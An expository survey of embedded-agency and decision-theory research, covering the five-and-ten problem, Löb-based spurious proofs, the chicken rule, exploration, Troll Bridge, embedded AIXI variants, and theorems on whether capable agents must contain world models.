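abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Decision Theory*, presented the problem on LessWrong, where Demski writes as abramdemski. One reader objected that people take the $10 without any difficulty. Demski replied that a person who knows she will take the $10 may also have absurd expectations about the alternative, for example that she would have to be blind to pick the $5. These expectations are harmless, because she ends up with the $10 anyway. A formal agent can have equally absurd expectations about the $10 while it takes the $5, and has no way to notice.

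### Dividing by zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs runs into a related problem. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that an agent gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. The agent's output follows from its source code, so an agent that knows its code is certain of its own act. Suppose it is certain to take the $5, and let T be "the agent takes the $10". For any result R, the conditional probability that EDT needs is

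P(R | T) = P(R and T) ÷ P(T) = 0 ÷ 0

which is undefined. EDT cannot score the $10 at all.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that real agents may become certain of what they are about to do, even though they don't know everything that follows from what they know. Allowing for hardware failures rules out complete certainty and so makes the fraction well defined, but it doesn't make the fraction's value sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong too. The agent therefore expects terrible results from going right, which is why it always goes left. Uncertainty about the problem doesn't help much. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often construct the spurious proof within that 95%.

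### The chicken rule

A more direct fix prevents the agent from knowing in advance what it will do. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it will take one action takes a different one. The name comes from "playing chicken with the universe".

In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule rules out the spurious proof. Suppose the agent could prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". It can also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the universe's source code. The payoff cannot be both 0 and 10, so the agent could prove that it does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, and its proof system would have proved something false. The spurious proof therefore cannot exist if the proof system proves only truths. Garrabrant notes in the discussion of the post that, given enough time, the agent will prove the correct payoff for each bill.

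One reader objected that the rule is incoherent because an agent can't act against its own algorithm. Vladimir Nesov replied that an agent that runs a computation about itself needs a response ready for every result it might get, even though only one will occur. If the agent would respond to "you take the $5" by taking the $10, an accurate computation can never return "you take the $5".

The rule was designed for reasoners that draw every consequence of what they prove, and Garrabrant pointed out that it can fail for more limited ones, which include every agent that could be built. A limited reasoner might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". The longer sentence would not trigger the rule, but it would be enough to complete the argument from Löb's theorem.

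### Forced exploration

An agent can also learn what an act leads to by sometimes doing it. With epsilon-exploration, it takes each available act with some small probability ε, regardless of what it currently believes. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, it would eventually take the $10 bill and correct its expectations. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat what it learned as applying only when it explores.

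Exploration solves many cases, but Garrabrant points out that an agent cannot reset the real world, so if it tries everything, it will eventually switch itself off. He considers a variant in which the agent almost never explores and instead learns from simulations of worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. This works only if the environment does not learn from the same simulations. Otherwise, the environment could reward or punish the agent in one world for what it did in another.

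Exploration can also mislead an agent, as Demski and Garrabrant show with a job interview. An agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer, who can read its source code, wants a guard with too much integrity to steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may be unable to predict the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The experiment would then suggest that stealing benefits the agent. But it measures only the effect of stealing unpredictably. If the agent normally stole, the interviewer would see this in the code and trust it much less.

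### Infinitesimal uncertainty and private randomness

In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, the user Gurkenglas proposed making ε infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The agent would then never divide by zero and never actually explore.

Gurkenglas's agent chooses a probability p of taking the $10, which is never exactly 0 or 1, and looks for a proof that its payoff is a particular linear function of p. Suppose it found a spurious proof that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 0. It would make p as small as possible and expect

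5(1 − ε) + 0ε = 5 − 5ε

The universe would actually pay

5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε

The proved sentence would be false. A proof of it would therefore not make it true, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

Garrabrant objected that this assumes the payoff is linear in p, and gave a counterexample. The agent and a predictor each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. The predictor knows the agent's probability p of choosing heads, but not the outcome of its random choice. It picks heads if p is below one half and tails otherwise. The agent therefore wins with probability p when p is below one half and 1 − p otherwise, so the payoff rises until p is one half and then falls. Gurkenglas replied that the agent could treat every randomised choice as a separate action, and would then correctly choose one half. But the agent can only set the problem up this way if it already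 knows that the predictor reacts to p. Garrabrant argued that working this out is the same task as working out how the agent's decision affects the prediction.

In his next example, two agents with the same source code each face the five-and-ten problem, and a consistency checker gives both nothing if they choose differently. Each agent can prove that it and its twin do the same thing, so its payoff is 5 + 5p. Using Löb's theorem, it can also prove that the twin takes the $5, in which case taking the $10 pays nothing and the payoff is 5 − 5p. Gurkenglas had not specified what an agent does with two conflicting functions, so Garrabrant assumed that it would default to the $5. The twin does the same, which makes the spurious proof's conclusion true. The agent's built-in doubt about its own act doesn't prevent this, because the proof is about the twin.

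Gurkenglas answered that the twin has the same infinitesimal doubt, so neither proof would work. With independent random bits, the two agents would match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and each would expect almost exactly $10. This calculation assumes that both agents are set to take the $10. If both were set to take the $5, an agent whose bit flipped would take the $10 while its twin took the $5, and would get nothing. Taking the $5 would then also look best, so the random bits give the agents no reason to prefer the arrangement where both take the $10.

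Garrabrant argues that the random bit reintroduces the separation between agent and environment. Because the bit is private, the agent can assume that nothing else in the world changes with it, so asking what happens when the bit flips is the same as intervening from outside to change only the act. Garrabrant concludes that a true source of private randomness lets an agent implement CDT. That solves the five-and-ten problem, but in Newcomb's problem a bit that the predictor can't see leaves the contents of box B unchanged, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The agent gets well-defined counterfactuals only by accepting CDT's answer to the question that separates CDT from its rivals.

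### Troll Bridge

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* discusses a harder case. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth +10 if it crosses safely. A troll may blow up the bridge with the agent on it, which is worth −10. In the standard version, the troll does this only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and the agent uses it for its own proofs. Almost no mathematician thinks it is inconsistent, so the agent should cross.

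An agent that scores acts by what it can prove about them will refuse. Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10":

1. Suppose the agent can prove P.
2. It then compares −10 with 0 and stays where it is.
3. If it crossed anyway, it must also have proved something better about crossing. Its axioms would then be inconsistent, the troll would blow up the bridge, and the agent would get −10.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P, so it never crosses.

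An EDT agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved also refuses to cross. Demski worries that the agent refuses regardless of its prior beliefs, although it could cross safely. He would consider refusal reasonable if agents refused only when they had serious doubts about arithmetic.

He distinguishes this from cases where a learning agent is unlucky. A troll that punishes only exploratory crossings would stop a learner that started out pessimistic, while an optimistic learner would cross, collect its reward and keep crossing. If the troll also punished every crossing without a record of earlier successes, no agent could cross safely, and staying put would not be a mistake.

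An agent that follows logic only loosely can avoid the problem because it doesn't fully accept the proof. Demski is uneasy about relying on this, since making the agent's beliefs more accurate would then make its decisions worse.

CDT, defined broadly to include any theory with separate counterfactuals, blocks step 2. The agent may prove that crossing leads to −10 and still assign crossing a high counterfactual value, so the proof doesn't stop it from crossing. Demski considers a permissive version whose main constraint is that a counterfactual about an act must come true if the agent performs that act. But he claims he can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money, against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. If he is right, EDT's expectations are correct even though its way of reaching them fails at Troll Bridge.

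Demski proposes that conditional and counterfactual expectations should agree in every situation that really occurs, without the agent computing one from the other. Suppose both currently value crossing at +10 and staying at 0. In the hypothetical where the agent has proved that crossing is bad, the conditional value of crossing falls, but the counterfactual value can stay at +10. The agent would then cross even in that hypothetical, so step 2 of the proof fails. Without the proof, nothing lowers the conditional value, and the two expectations never diverge in reality.

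A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differed. Demski replies that such a troll would punish everyone who decides differently from EDT. EDT agents don't cross, so he argues that nobody should and that there is no dilemma. His reply is plausible, but so far he has only specified what a theory should do. He says he has not yet constructed the rule that would make the two expectations converge through learning while letting them differ in hypotheticals. He also rejects forced exploration, because an agent that explored everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. He wants the agent to experiment only when the information seems worth the risk.

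### Causal and evidential decision theory over many steps

The examples so far involve one decision. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define what CDT and EDT recommend to an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. The world has a hidden state s, which may contain facts about the agent that the agent does not know. The agent's model μ gives the probability of each state, of each of the agent's own actions and of each observation:

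μ(s, history) = μ(s) × product over steps i of μ(aᵢ | s, earlier events) × μ(eᵢ | s, earlier events, aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the action at step i and eᵢ is the observation that follows. The definition requires every action to have positive probability in the model, to avoid dividing by zero. The agent's real policy is deterministic, so Everitt and colleagues accept that the model will differ from reality on this point. They assume the model is accurate in every way that matters to the agent, which rules out the distorted expectations of the cosmic-ray example.

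As in the one-step theories, only an evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence about the hidden state s. Over many steps, it can count either its next action alone or its entire future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove that this distinction makes no difference to a causal agent, because it learns nothing about s by imagining that it fixes its future actions.

One of their examples is a version of the smoking lesion, in which a parasite makes people more likely to pet kittens. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may meet a kitten later. In another, the agent can pay $300,000 before Newcomb's prediction to sign a contract that costs it a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. They also consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into box B before it chooses. The three theories give these results:

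| Problem | Next action as evidence | Whole policy as evidence | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite and kitten | See the doctor, don't pet | Skip the doctor, don't pet | See the doctor, pet |
| Newcomb with a contract | Don't sign, take one box | Don't sign, take one box | Sign, take one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | Don't look, take one box | Don't look, take one box | Indifferent to looking, take both |

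The agent that uses its whole policy as evidence skips the doctor because it already knows that it would not pet a kitten, and it takes this as a sign that it is healthy. The causal agent signs the contract because signing can still influence the prediction. With a reliable predictor, signing gets it $700,000 instead of $1,000, while the evidential agents get $1,000,000 without paying for the contract. The evidential agents refuse to look into the box because they would take both boxes if they saw what was inside.

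Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much utility an agent obtains by following them. They conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer, because CDT does badly in the Newcomb problems and EDT does badly in the parasite problem.

The formal treatment by Everitt and colleagues also shows that a causal agent's decision can depend on how the modeller represents uncertainty. The modeller can move uncertainty out of the hidden state and into ordinary chance without changing the probability of any action or observation. Evidential agents then behave the same, but a causal agent may change its decision. There is no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues add that their agents are not fully embedded, since the causal graph leaves out the logical connection between an agent and an opponent that runs the same source code.

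### An agent that predicts a universe containing itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that treats the agent's next action as evidence, and adds a way for the agent to learn its model.

They define a universe as a probability distribution over the entire sequence of the agent's actions and observations. The agent is therefore one half of the universe and its environment is the other. The agent begins with a prior weight w(λ) for each universe λ in some large class, and its predictions are the weighted average

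ρ(history) = sum over universes λ of w(λ) × λ(history)

The agent updates the weights after every observation, as any Bayesian agent does. Unlike AIXI, it also updates them after each of its own actions, because an action is evidence about which universe the agent is in.

The agent then follows what Meulemans and colleagues call an embedded best response, the policy with the highest expected reward when the policy determines the actions and ρ gives the probability of each observation given those actions. They chose an evidential rule partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because current machine learning models estimate conditional probabilities. They did not use functional decision theory (FDT) because they considered it hard to formalise in this setting.

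The results depend on two assumptions. A "grain of uncertainty" means that ρ gives every history and every next action a probability above zero, so the conditional probabilities always exist. A "grain of truth" means that, for some constant C above zero, ρ gives every history at least C times its probability under the true universe.

Under the second assumption, the agent's predictions about itself and everything else converge to the truth with probability 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games where every agent sees all moves. Each agent then plays a best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are almost exactly right about what actually happens. If the agents share the same ρ, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium, in which they all use the same account of how one agent's policy depends on another's.

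A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this leads to cooperation. In each round, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy and 1 − α to the other running an independently drawn policy. Cooperating gets an agent 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against an independent player, whatever that player does. The agent should therefore cooperate when α is greater than 1/2.

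Let m(k) be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first k rounds when its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight α × m(k), since one draw explains both players. The other hypothesis needs two matching draws, so its weight is (1 − α) × m(k)². The copy is the more likely explanation when

α > m(k) ÷ (1 + m(k))

Before the first round, m(0) is 1, so agents with α above one half cooperate immediately. Other agents start by defecting. Each round in which their actions match makes coincidence a less likely explanation, and they may eventually switch to cooperating permanently. If a quarter of the prior weight belongs to policies that would defect forever, the threshold for α falls towards 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2, so agents with α at or below 0.2 never switch. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because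 a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

### Acts the agent never takes

Once these agents are certain to cooperate, the 0 ÷ 0 problem returns. Meulemans and colleagues define the missing probabilities as limits. In one series of models, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and ε shrinks to zero. In every model, the probability that the other player defects, given that the agent does, is ε ÷ ε = 1. The agent therefore expects 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so cooperation is stable.

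But one could instead give the probability ε to the outcome where the agent defects and the other player cooperates, which would make defecting look worth 3. Both series end with the same certain prediction of mutual cooperation, so no observation could show which is right. This resembles Gurkenglas's infinitesimals and leaves the same gap. In an embedded equilibrium, the missing information comes from outside, as a given distribution over how the agents' policies might be related.

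The problem is worse when agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent could take $5 bills forever because it is convinced that touching a $10 bill would be catastrophic, and it would never observe anything that contradicted this. The result shows only that such beliefs are possible, so an agent with a sensible prior need not end up with them. The result also holds for Bayesian agents that leave themselves out of their models. Meulemans and colleagues suggest more active exploration, but that brings back the risk of irreversible mistakes.

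### Self-predicting versions of AIXI

The assumption of a grain of truth is hard to satisfy. Adding an agent's policy to the class of hypotheses changes the agent's predictions. This can change its best policy, and the new policy may lie outside the enlarged class. AIXI lies outside the class of environments it considers, so it has no guarantee of learning to predict a world that contains another AIXI.

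Earlier work used a reflective oracle to solve the problem of self-reference for agents outside their environment. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues extend this solution to embedded agents. They also prove that an alternative exists, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

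Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own behaviour. It keeps a weighted set of policies that it might be running and picks the action that looks best if it later behaves as predicted. As it observes itself making small improvements on its predicted behaviour, it comes to expect more of them. Under further assumptions, it converges to AIXI, although Catt and colleagues did not prove that their set of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy.

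Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so in the twin prisoner's dilemma it learns nothing from its own action about what its twin will do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agent behaves like a non-embedded one if its prior treats policy and environment as independent. A self-model therefore changes behaviour in this dilemma only if it allows for a connection between the agent and the rest of the world.

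Joint AIXI, from concurrent work by Wyeth and Hutter, predicts actions and observations together. But with the usual prior over computable hypotheses, its own behaviour lies outside the hypotheses it considers, and it fails to learn certain adversarial sequences.

An agent can also get the benefits of embeddedness from a false model. Meulemans and colleagues describe a non-embedded agent that gives probability α to an environment that copies its moves. It cooperates with its twin under the same threshold as the embedded agent. It wrongly believes that its choice causes the other player to cooperate, but nothing it sees will contradict this. They consider a large α harder to justify here, because the copying environment is an ad hoc addition, whereas identical agents are a natural feature of a simple universe. The example still counts against the claim that an agent must represent itself as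 part of the world to cooperate with a copy.

### Which agents the proofs apply to

The five-and-ten proof requires an agent that has its own source code, searches long enough to find proofs about it, and acts on any conditional that it proves. A program that just calculates that the $5 bill pays 5 and the $10 bill pays 10 avoids the problem because its programmer has already separated the agent from the world and written the payoff as a function of the act.

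Demski and Garrabrant say they studied the problem because it reveals a confusion about what "the consequences of an action" means, even when everything about the world is known, and not because they expect intelligent machines to fail by predicting their own actions. The proofs thus support a limited version of the engineering claim, which is that if an agent decides by reasoning deductively about a world that includes itself, its designer has to supply an account of counterfactuals.

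The proofs don't settle the question for bounded agents. A learner that doesn't reason logically about itself can't construct the argument from Löb's theorem, and an agent with loose reasoning may avoid it by luck. Either kind of agent can still wrongly believe that an option is bad and never test it. Demski's worry about looseness also suggests that an agent could be safe from Troll Bridge while its reasoning is poor and become vulnerable as its reasoning improves, though nobody has shown that this would happen in an existing system.

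## Whether a capable agent must have a model of the world

The agents in these proofs start with a description of their world, often as source code. A learning agent must build its own description or manage without one. In his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action alone. Other researchers have tried to prove the opposite, that anything that acts well enough must contain a model of what it acts on. Because an embedded agent is part of its world, such a proof might seem to show that the agent must model itself too.

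The term "world model" has no fixed meaning. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. The theorems use narrower definitions, which differ in how much a system must contain to count as having a model.

### The good regulator theorem

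Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to events in a system. The system produces an event s, the regulator produces a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimising their entropy:

H(Z) = −sum over outcomes z of p(z) × log p(z)

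The entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response r to a given event s, so r = h(s) for some function h.

To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes answers the same event s with two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from the less common outcome to the more common one lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to s must therefore all lead to the same outcome. One can keep a single response for each s and discard the others, which leaves a function.

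*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses the common example of a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature. If the thermostat sets the heater high in cold weather and low in mild weather, its settings are a translation of the weather. Conant and Ashby call this translation a model. They conclude that successful regulation requires making a model, and that the brain must model its environment insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently.

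The title of Conant and Ashby's paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", is stronger than their theorem. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. A thermostat that tosses a coin to choose between two heater settings with the same effect would be an example. The function h, which maps the system's states to the regulator's, can also be constant. If one setting keeps a well-insulated room at the same temperature in all weather, a regulator that always chooses it satisfies the theorem without containing any information about the weather. Low entropy also isn't the same as success in the ordinary sense, since a room that is always at the same freezing temperature has an entropy of zero.

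Most household thermostats measure the room's temperature, not the weather, so they react only after the room's temperature has changed. Conant and Ashby regard this as a primitive form of regulation, because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. They contrast it with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air, whose brain temperature rises without falling first because its nervous system detects the cold at the skin. They apply their theorem to both kinds of regulation, but in a weaker sense to regulators that respond only after an error.

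Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) has what "may be the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables, parameters or structure from information about them, and the proof doesn't require a regulator to do that.

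### Wentworth's repair and the internal model principle

In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator sees only an observation X, which carries partial information about the system's state S. It must store what it learns in a memory M before another input tells it which task it faces. Suppose the tasks are so varied that any two observations supporting different beliefs about S call for different responses in at least one task. A regulator that does as well as possible on every task must then store enough to recover the whole probability distribution P(S | X), and the smallest memory that works contains only this distribution.

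For example, someone who looks at the sky only to decide whether to take an umbrella needs to remember one bit. If she may also have to decide about a picnic, a flight and a harvest, and each is worth the risk at a different chance of rain, she needs to remember the chance of rain itself, which is much closer to the ordinary idea of a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also handles partial observation, and does not assume that the system's state and the regulator's response fully determine the outcome.

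Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle, which involves a more concrete kind of model. Francis and Wonham set it out for linear systems in 1976. Under the principle, a controller that keeps bringing the error back to zero, even if the controlled system differs slightly from what the designer assumed, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

Suppose a room loses heat at a constant rate. A controller that heats in proportion to the temperature error would stop heating if the error reached zero, so the room settles below its target. An integrator, which adds up past errors, fixes this because its output stays constant when the error is zero. A component that stays constant when left alone is a model of a constant disturbance. Cancelling a disturbance that rises and falls every day requires a component that oscillates with the same period.

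Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem both define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that don't use a model. An integrator seems to be a fair example, because it is a running total that the controller never uses to work out what would happen under a different heater setting.

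### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a stricter definition. Their world model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s

They prove that an investigator can calculate this estimate from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its architecture or training.

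The environment has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent has at least two actions and sees the complete state. It can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, so it can recover from any mistake.

To meet a goal, the agent must reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in a fixed order, and it may include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot could meet its goal either by repairing a machine in a series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

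The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume that it is competent in the following sense, for every goal up to depth n:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

This is a regret bound, because it limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. An optimal agent has a failure rate δ of 0, and any agent meets the bound when δ is 1. The agent doesn't have to satisfy any axioms of rationality.

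Suppose the investigator wants to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The investigator gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. Both require it to return to s and take action a, N times in total. One opening action commits the agent to ending up in s′ at most k times, and another commits it to doing so more than k times.

The number of times the agent lands in s′ follows a binomial distribution with mean Np. A competent agent bets on "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. The investigator raises k step by step and notes the value k* at which the agent switches. An optimal agent switches at the median of the distribution, which is close to Np, so k*/N is an estimate of p. The investigator needs only the agent's first action for each k, so nobody has to run the trials.

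If p = 0.3 and N = 50, the chance of more than 14 successes is about 55%, and the chance of at most 15 is about 57%, so an optimal agent switches at k = 15. The estimate is 15/50, or 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the wrong bet at 14 or 15 would reduce its chance of success by at least 19%.

N trials correspond to a depth of n = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never larger than

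|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the example, n is 101. The numerator is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the denominator is 100 × 0.9 = 90, which gives a maximum error of about 0.068. The bound is cautious, since the estimate in this case is exact. Other values give these results:

| True probability p | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.068 |
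| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.205 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 901 | 0.068 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it does this well on deep enough goals. In the last row, however, the maximum error is larger than the probability itself, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent can tell a one-in-a-hundred event from an impossible one.

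### Agents that plan one step ahead

The result does not hold for agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices reveal nothing about any transition probability.

An agent like this needs to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants, but not how likely that is. If all actions have exactly the same effects, every choice is optimal whether the probability p of reaching s′ is 0.01 or 0.99, so p can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

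The exception matters for the conceptual claim that acting optimisers already embody a decision theory. An optimiser that acts for immediate results can make the right choices with only a ranking of its actions, without the probabilities that the usual formulas for expected utility start from.

### What the agent contains

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model. They point out that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A huge table that listed the right opening action for every goal would also count as encoding a world model, although it contains nothing recognisable as a simulation. This is similar to Thobani's worry about the older theorems, but the table at least contains enough information to predict what the environment will do.

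The theorem also differs from older results about rational agents. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility according to some set of beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds. This assumption rules out the agent that takes $5 bills forever because it wrongly expects disaster from a $10 bill, since that agent would fail at any goal that required the $10.

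An experiment tested the recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents were trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then queried with goals of various depths. The average error fell from 0.171 for the agents with the least training at the shallowest depth setting to 0.031 for those with the most training at the deepest. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

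However, these agents were model-based, meaning each learned an explicit model and planned with it. The recovery method had no access to this model, so the experiment tests the method fairly, but it provides no evidence that agents trained without an explicit model acquire a model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites their result as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and describes a language model trained to simulate the environments these agents work in. The theorem implies that any agent competent enough for it to apply already has the information in a world model. A separate simulator may well be useful, but the theorem doesn't show that anyone has to build one.

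### Causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a related theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They show that an agent that keeps performing well under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. The 2025 theorem instead concerns agents that pursue many goals in one environment.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes in how its environment works than to pursue many goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a boiler's state includes its pressure and the reading on its gauge. An agent can learn how each of its actions affects both numbers without knowing whether the pressure moves the gauge or the gauge moves the pressure. As long as the boiler works normally, the agent can achieve any goal about either number. If someone jams the gauge, the agent needs to know which one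 causes the other.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to examine how much causal knowledge competence requires. Competence at goals like those in the 2025 theorem is enough to recover approximate answers to questions of the form "what happens if the agent does a?", but generally not to what Pearl calls counterfactuals, which compare two actions in the same circumstances. For example, a gambler who knows that two slot machines each pay half the time can't tell from this whether the right-hand machine would have paid on an occasion when the left-hand one did.

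To reach the causal conclusion, Nayebi has to assume that choosing an action has approximately the same effect as an outside intervention that sets the action. Under that assumption, the probabilities EDT and CDT use are approximately equal. The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem because the assumption fails there. We therefore can't tell from an agent's competence in the environments these theorems cover which theory it would follow when the two conflict.

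### Randomness, averages and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomises, sees everything and meets its standard on every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes the first two assumptions. A randomising agent's choices reveal less. With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the paper's bound allows an error of about 0.113, compared with 0.068 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The failure rate δ also has to be below one half, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

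Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The investigator can ask the agent to choose between r successes in a row, which has probability pʳ, and m failures in a row, which has probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Varying r and m gives an estimate of p whose error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original bound's 1/√n.

The result still holds if the agent can't see the complete state, even if all states look the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually carry out all the trials. Only the opening bet requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and all states looked alike, an optimal agent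 would not need to know the transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking a long time.

Nayebi replaces the requirement on every goal with a limit on average regret across a set of test goals. This is more realistic, but one term in the resulting error bound is always larger than the average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. Under the original requirement, greater depth can make up for any failure rate below 1.

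Nayebi uses bets on future observations to prove that agents with incomplete information need memory to perform well. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance after the first and a 25% chance after the second. An agent whose memory treats the histories as identical has to bet the same way after both. If it bets on the event, it wins 75% of the time after the first history but only 25% after the second, where betting against the event would have won 75%. Its regret, measured as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, is 0 after the first history and 2/3 after the second, or 1/3 on average. Randomising doesn't improve the average. An agent with lower average regret must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

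Wentworth's repair and the theorem of Richens and colleagues both rely on the principle that an agent facing varied tasks must keep the information those tasks depend on. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A robot that only has to keep a room warm may need almost no model, which is compatible with Brooks's view of simple behaviour.

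### Models that leave out the modeller

All of these theorems separate the agent from its environment. In the 2025 theorem, the agent is a rule that maps goals and histories to actions, and the transition probabilities don't depend on which rule the agent follows. This is Alexei's situation. The framework doesn't cover an environment with a predictor that reads the agent's code, because there the result of an action depends on the rule that produced it.

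The state could include parts of the agent, such as a robot's battery level and the position of its arm. A competent robot must then know how its actions affect them. In that case, the theorem implies that the robot must model its own body, but only as a set of objects it can control.

Including the agent's decision-making part in the state causes further problems. A state that contained everything in the agent's processor would determine its next action, so every other action would have probability zero and the 0 ÷ 0 problem would return. The agent would also have to observe its own complete state, which it has no room to store. And if it could destroy its processor, some states would be impossible to leave, which violates the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof therefore can't be extended to an embedded agent simply by enlarging the state.

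In 2019 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a self-unaware oracle, a system that would answer questions using a world model that contains no concept of the system itself. It could know a great deal about computers, including the one it runs on, without connecting that knowledge to its own answers. The idea is attractive for safety because a system that doesn't represent its answers as events in the world has no obvious way to choose them for their effects.

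An oracle that doesn't model the effect of its own forecasts can be accurate as long as they don't influence what it predicts. Suppose that 900 people visit a beach when nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of x visitors reduces the number to 900 − x/2. An oracle that has learned from days without forecasts publishes 900, and 450 people come. An oracle that models the effect of its forecast can solve x = 900 − x/2 and publish the correct number, 600.

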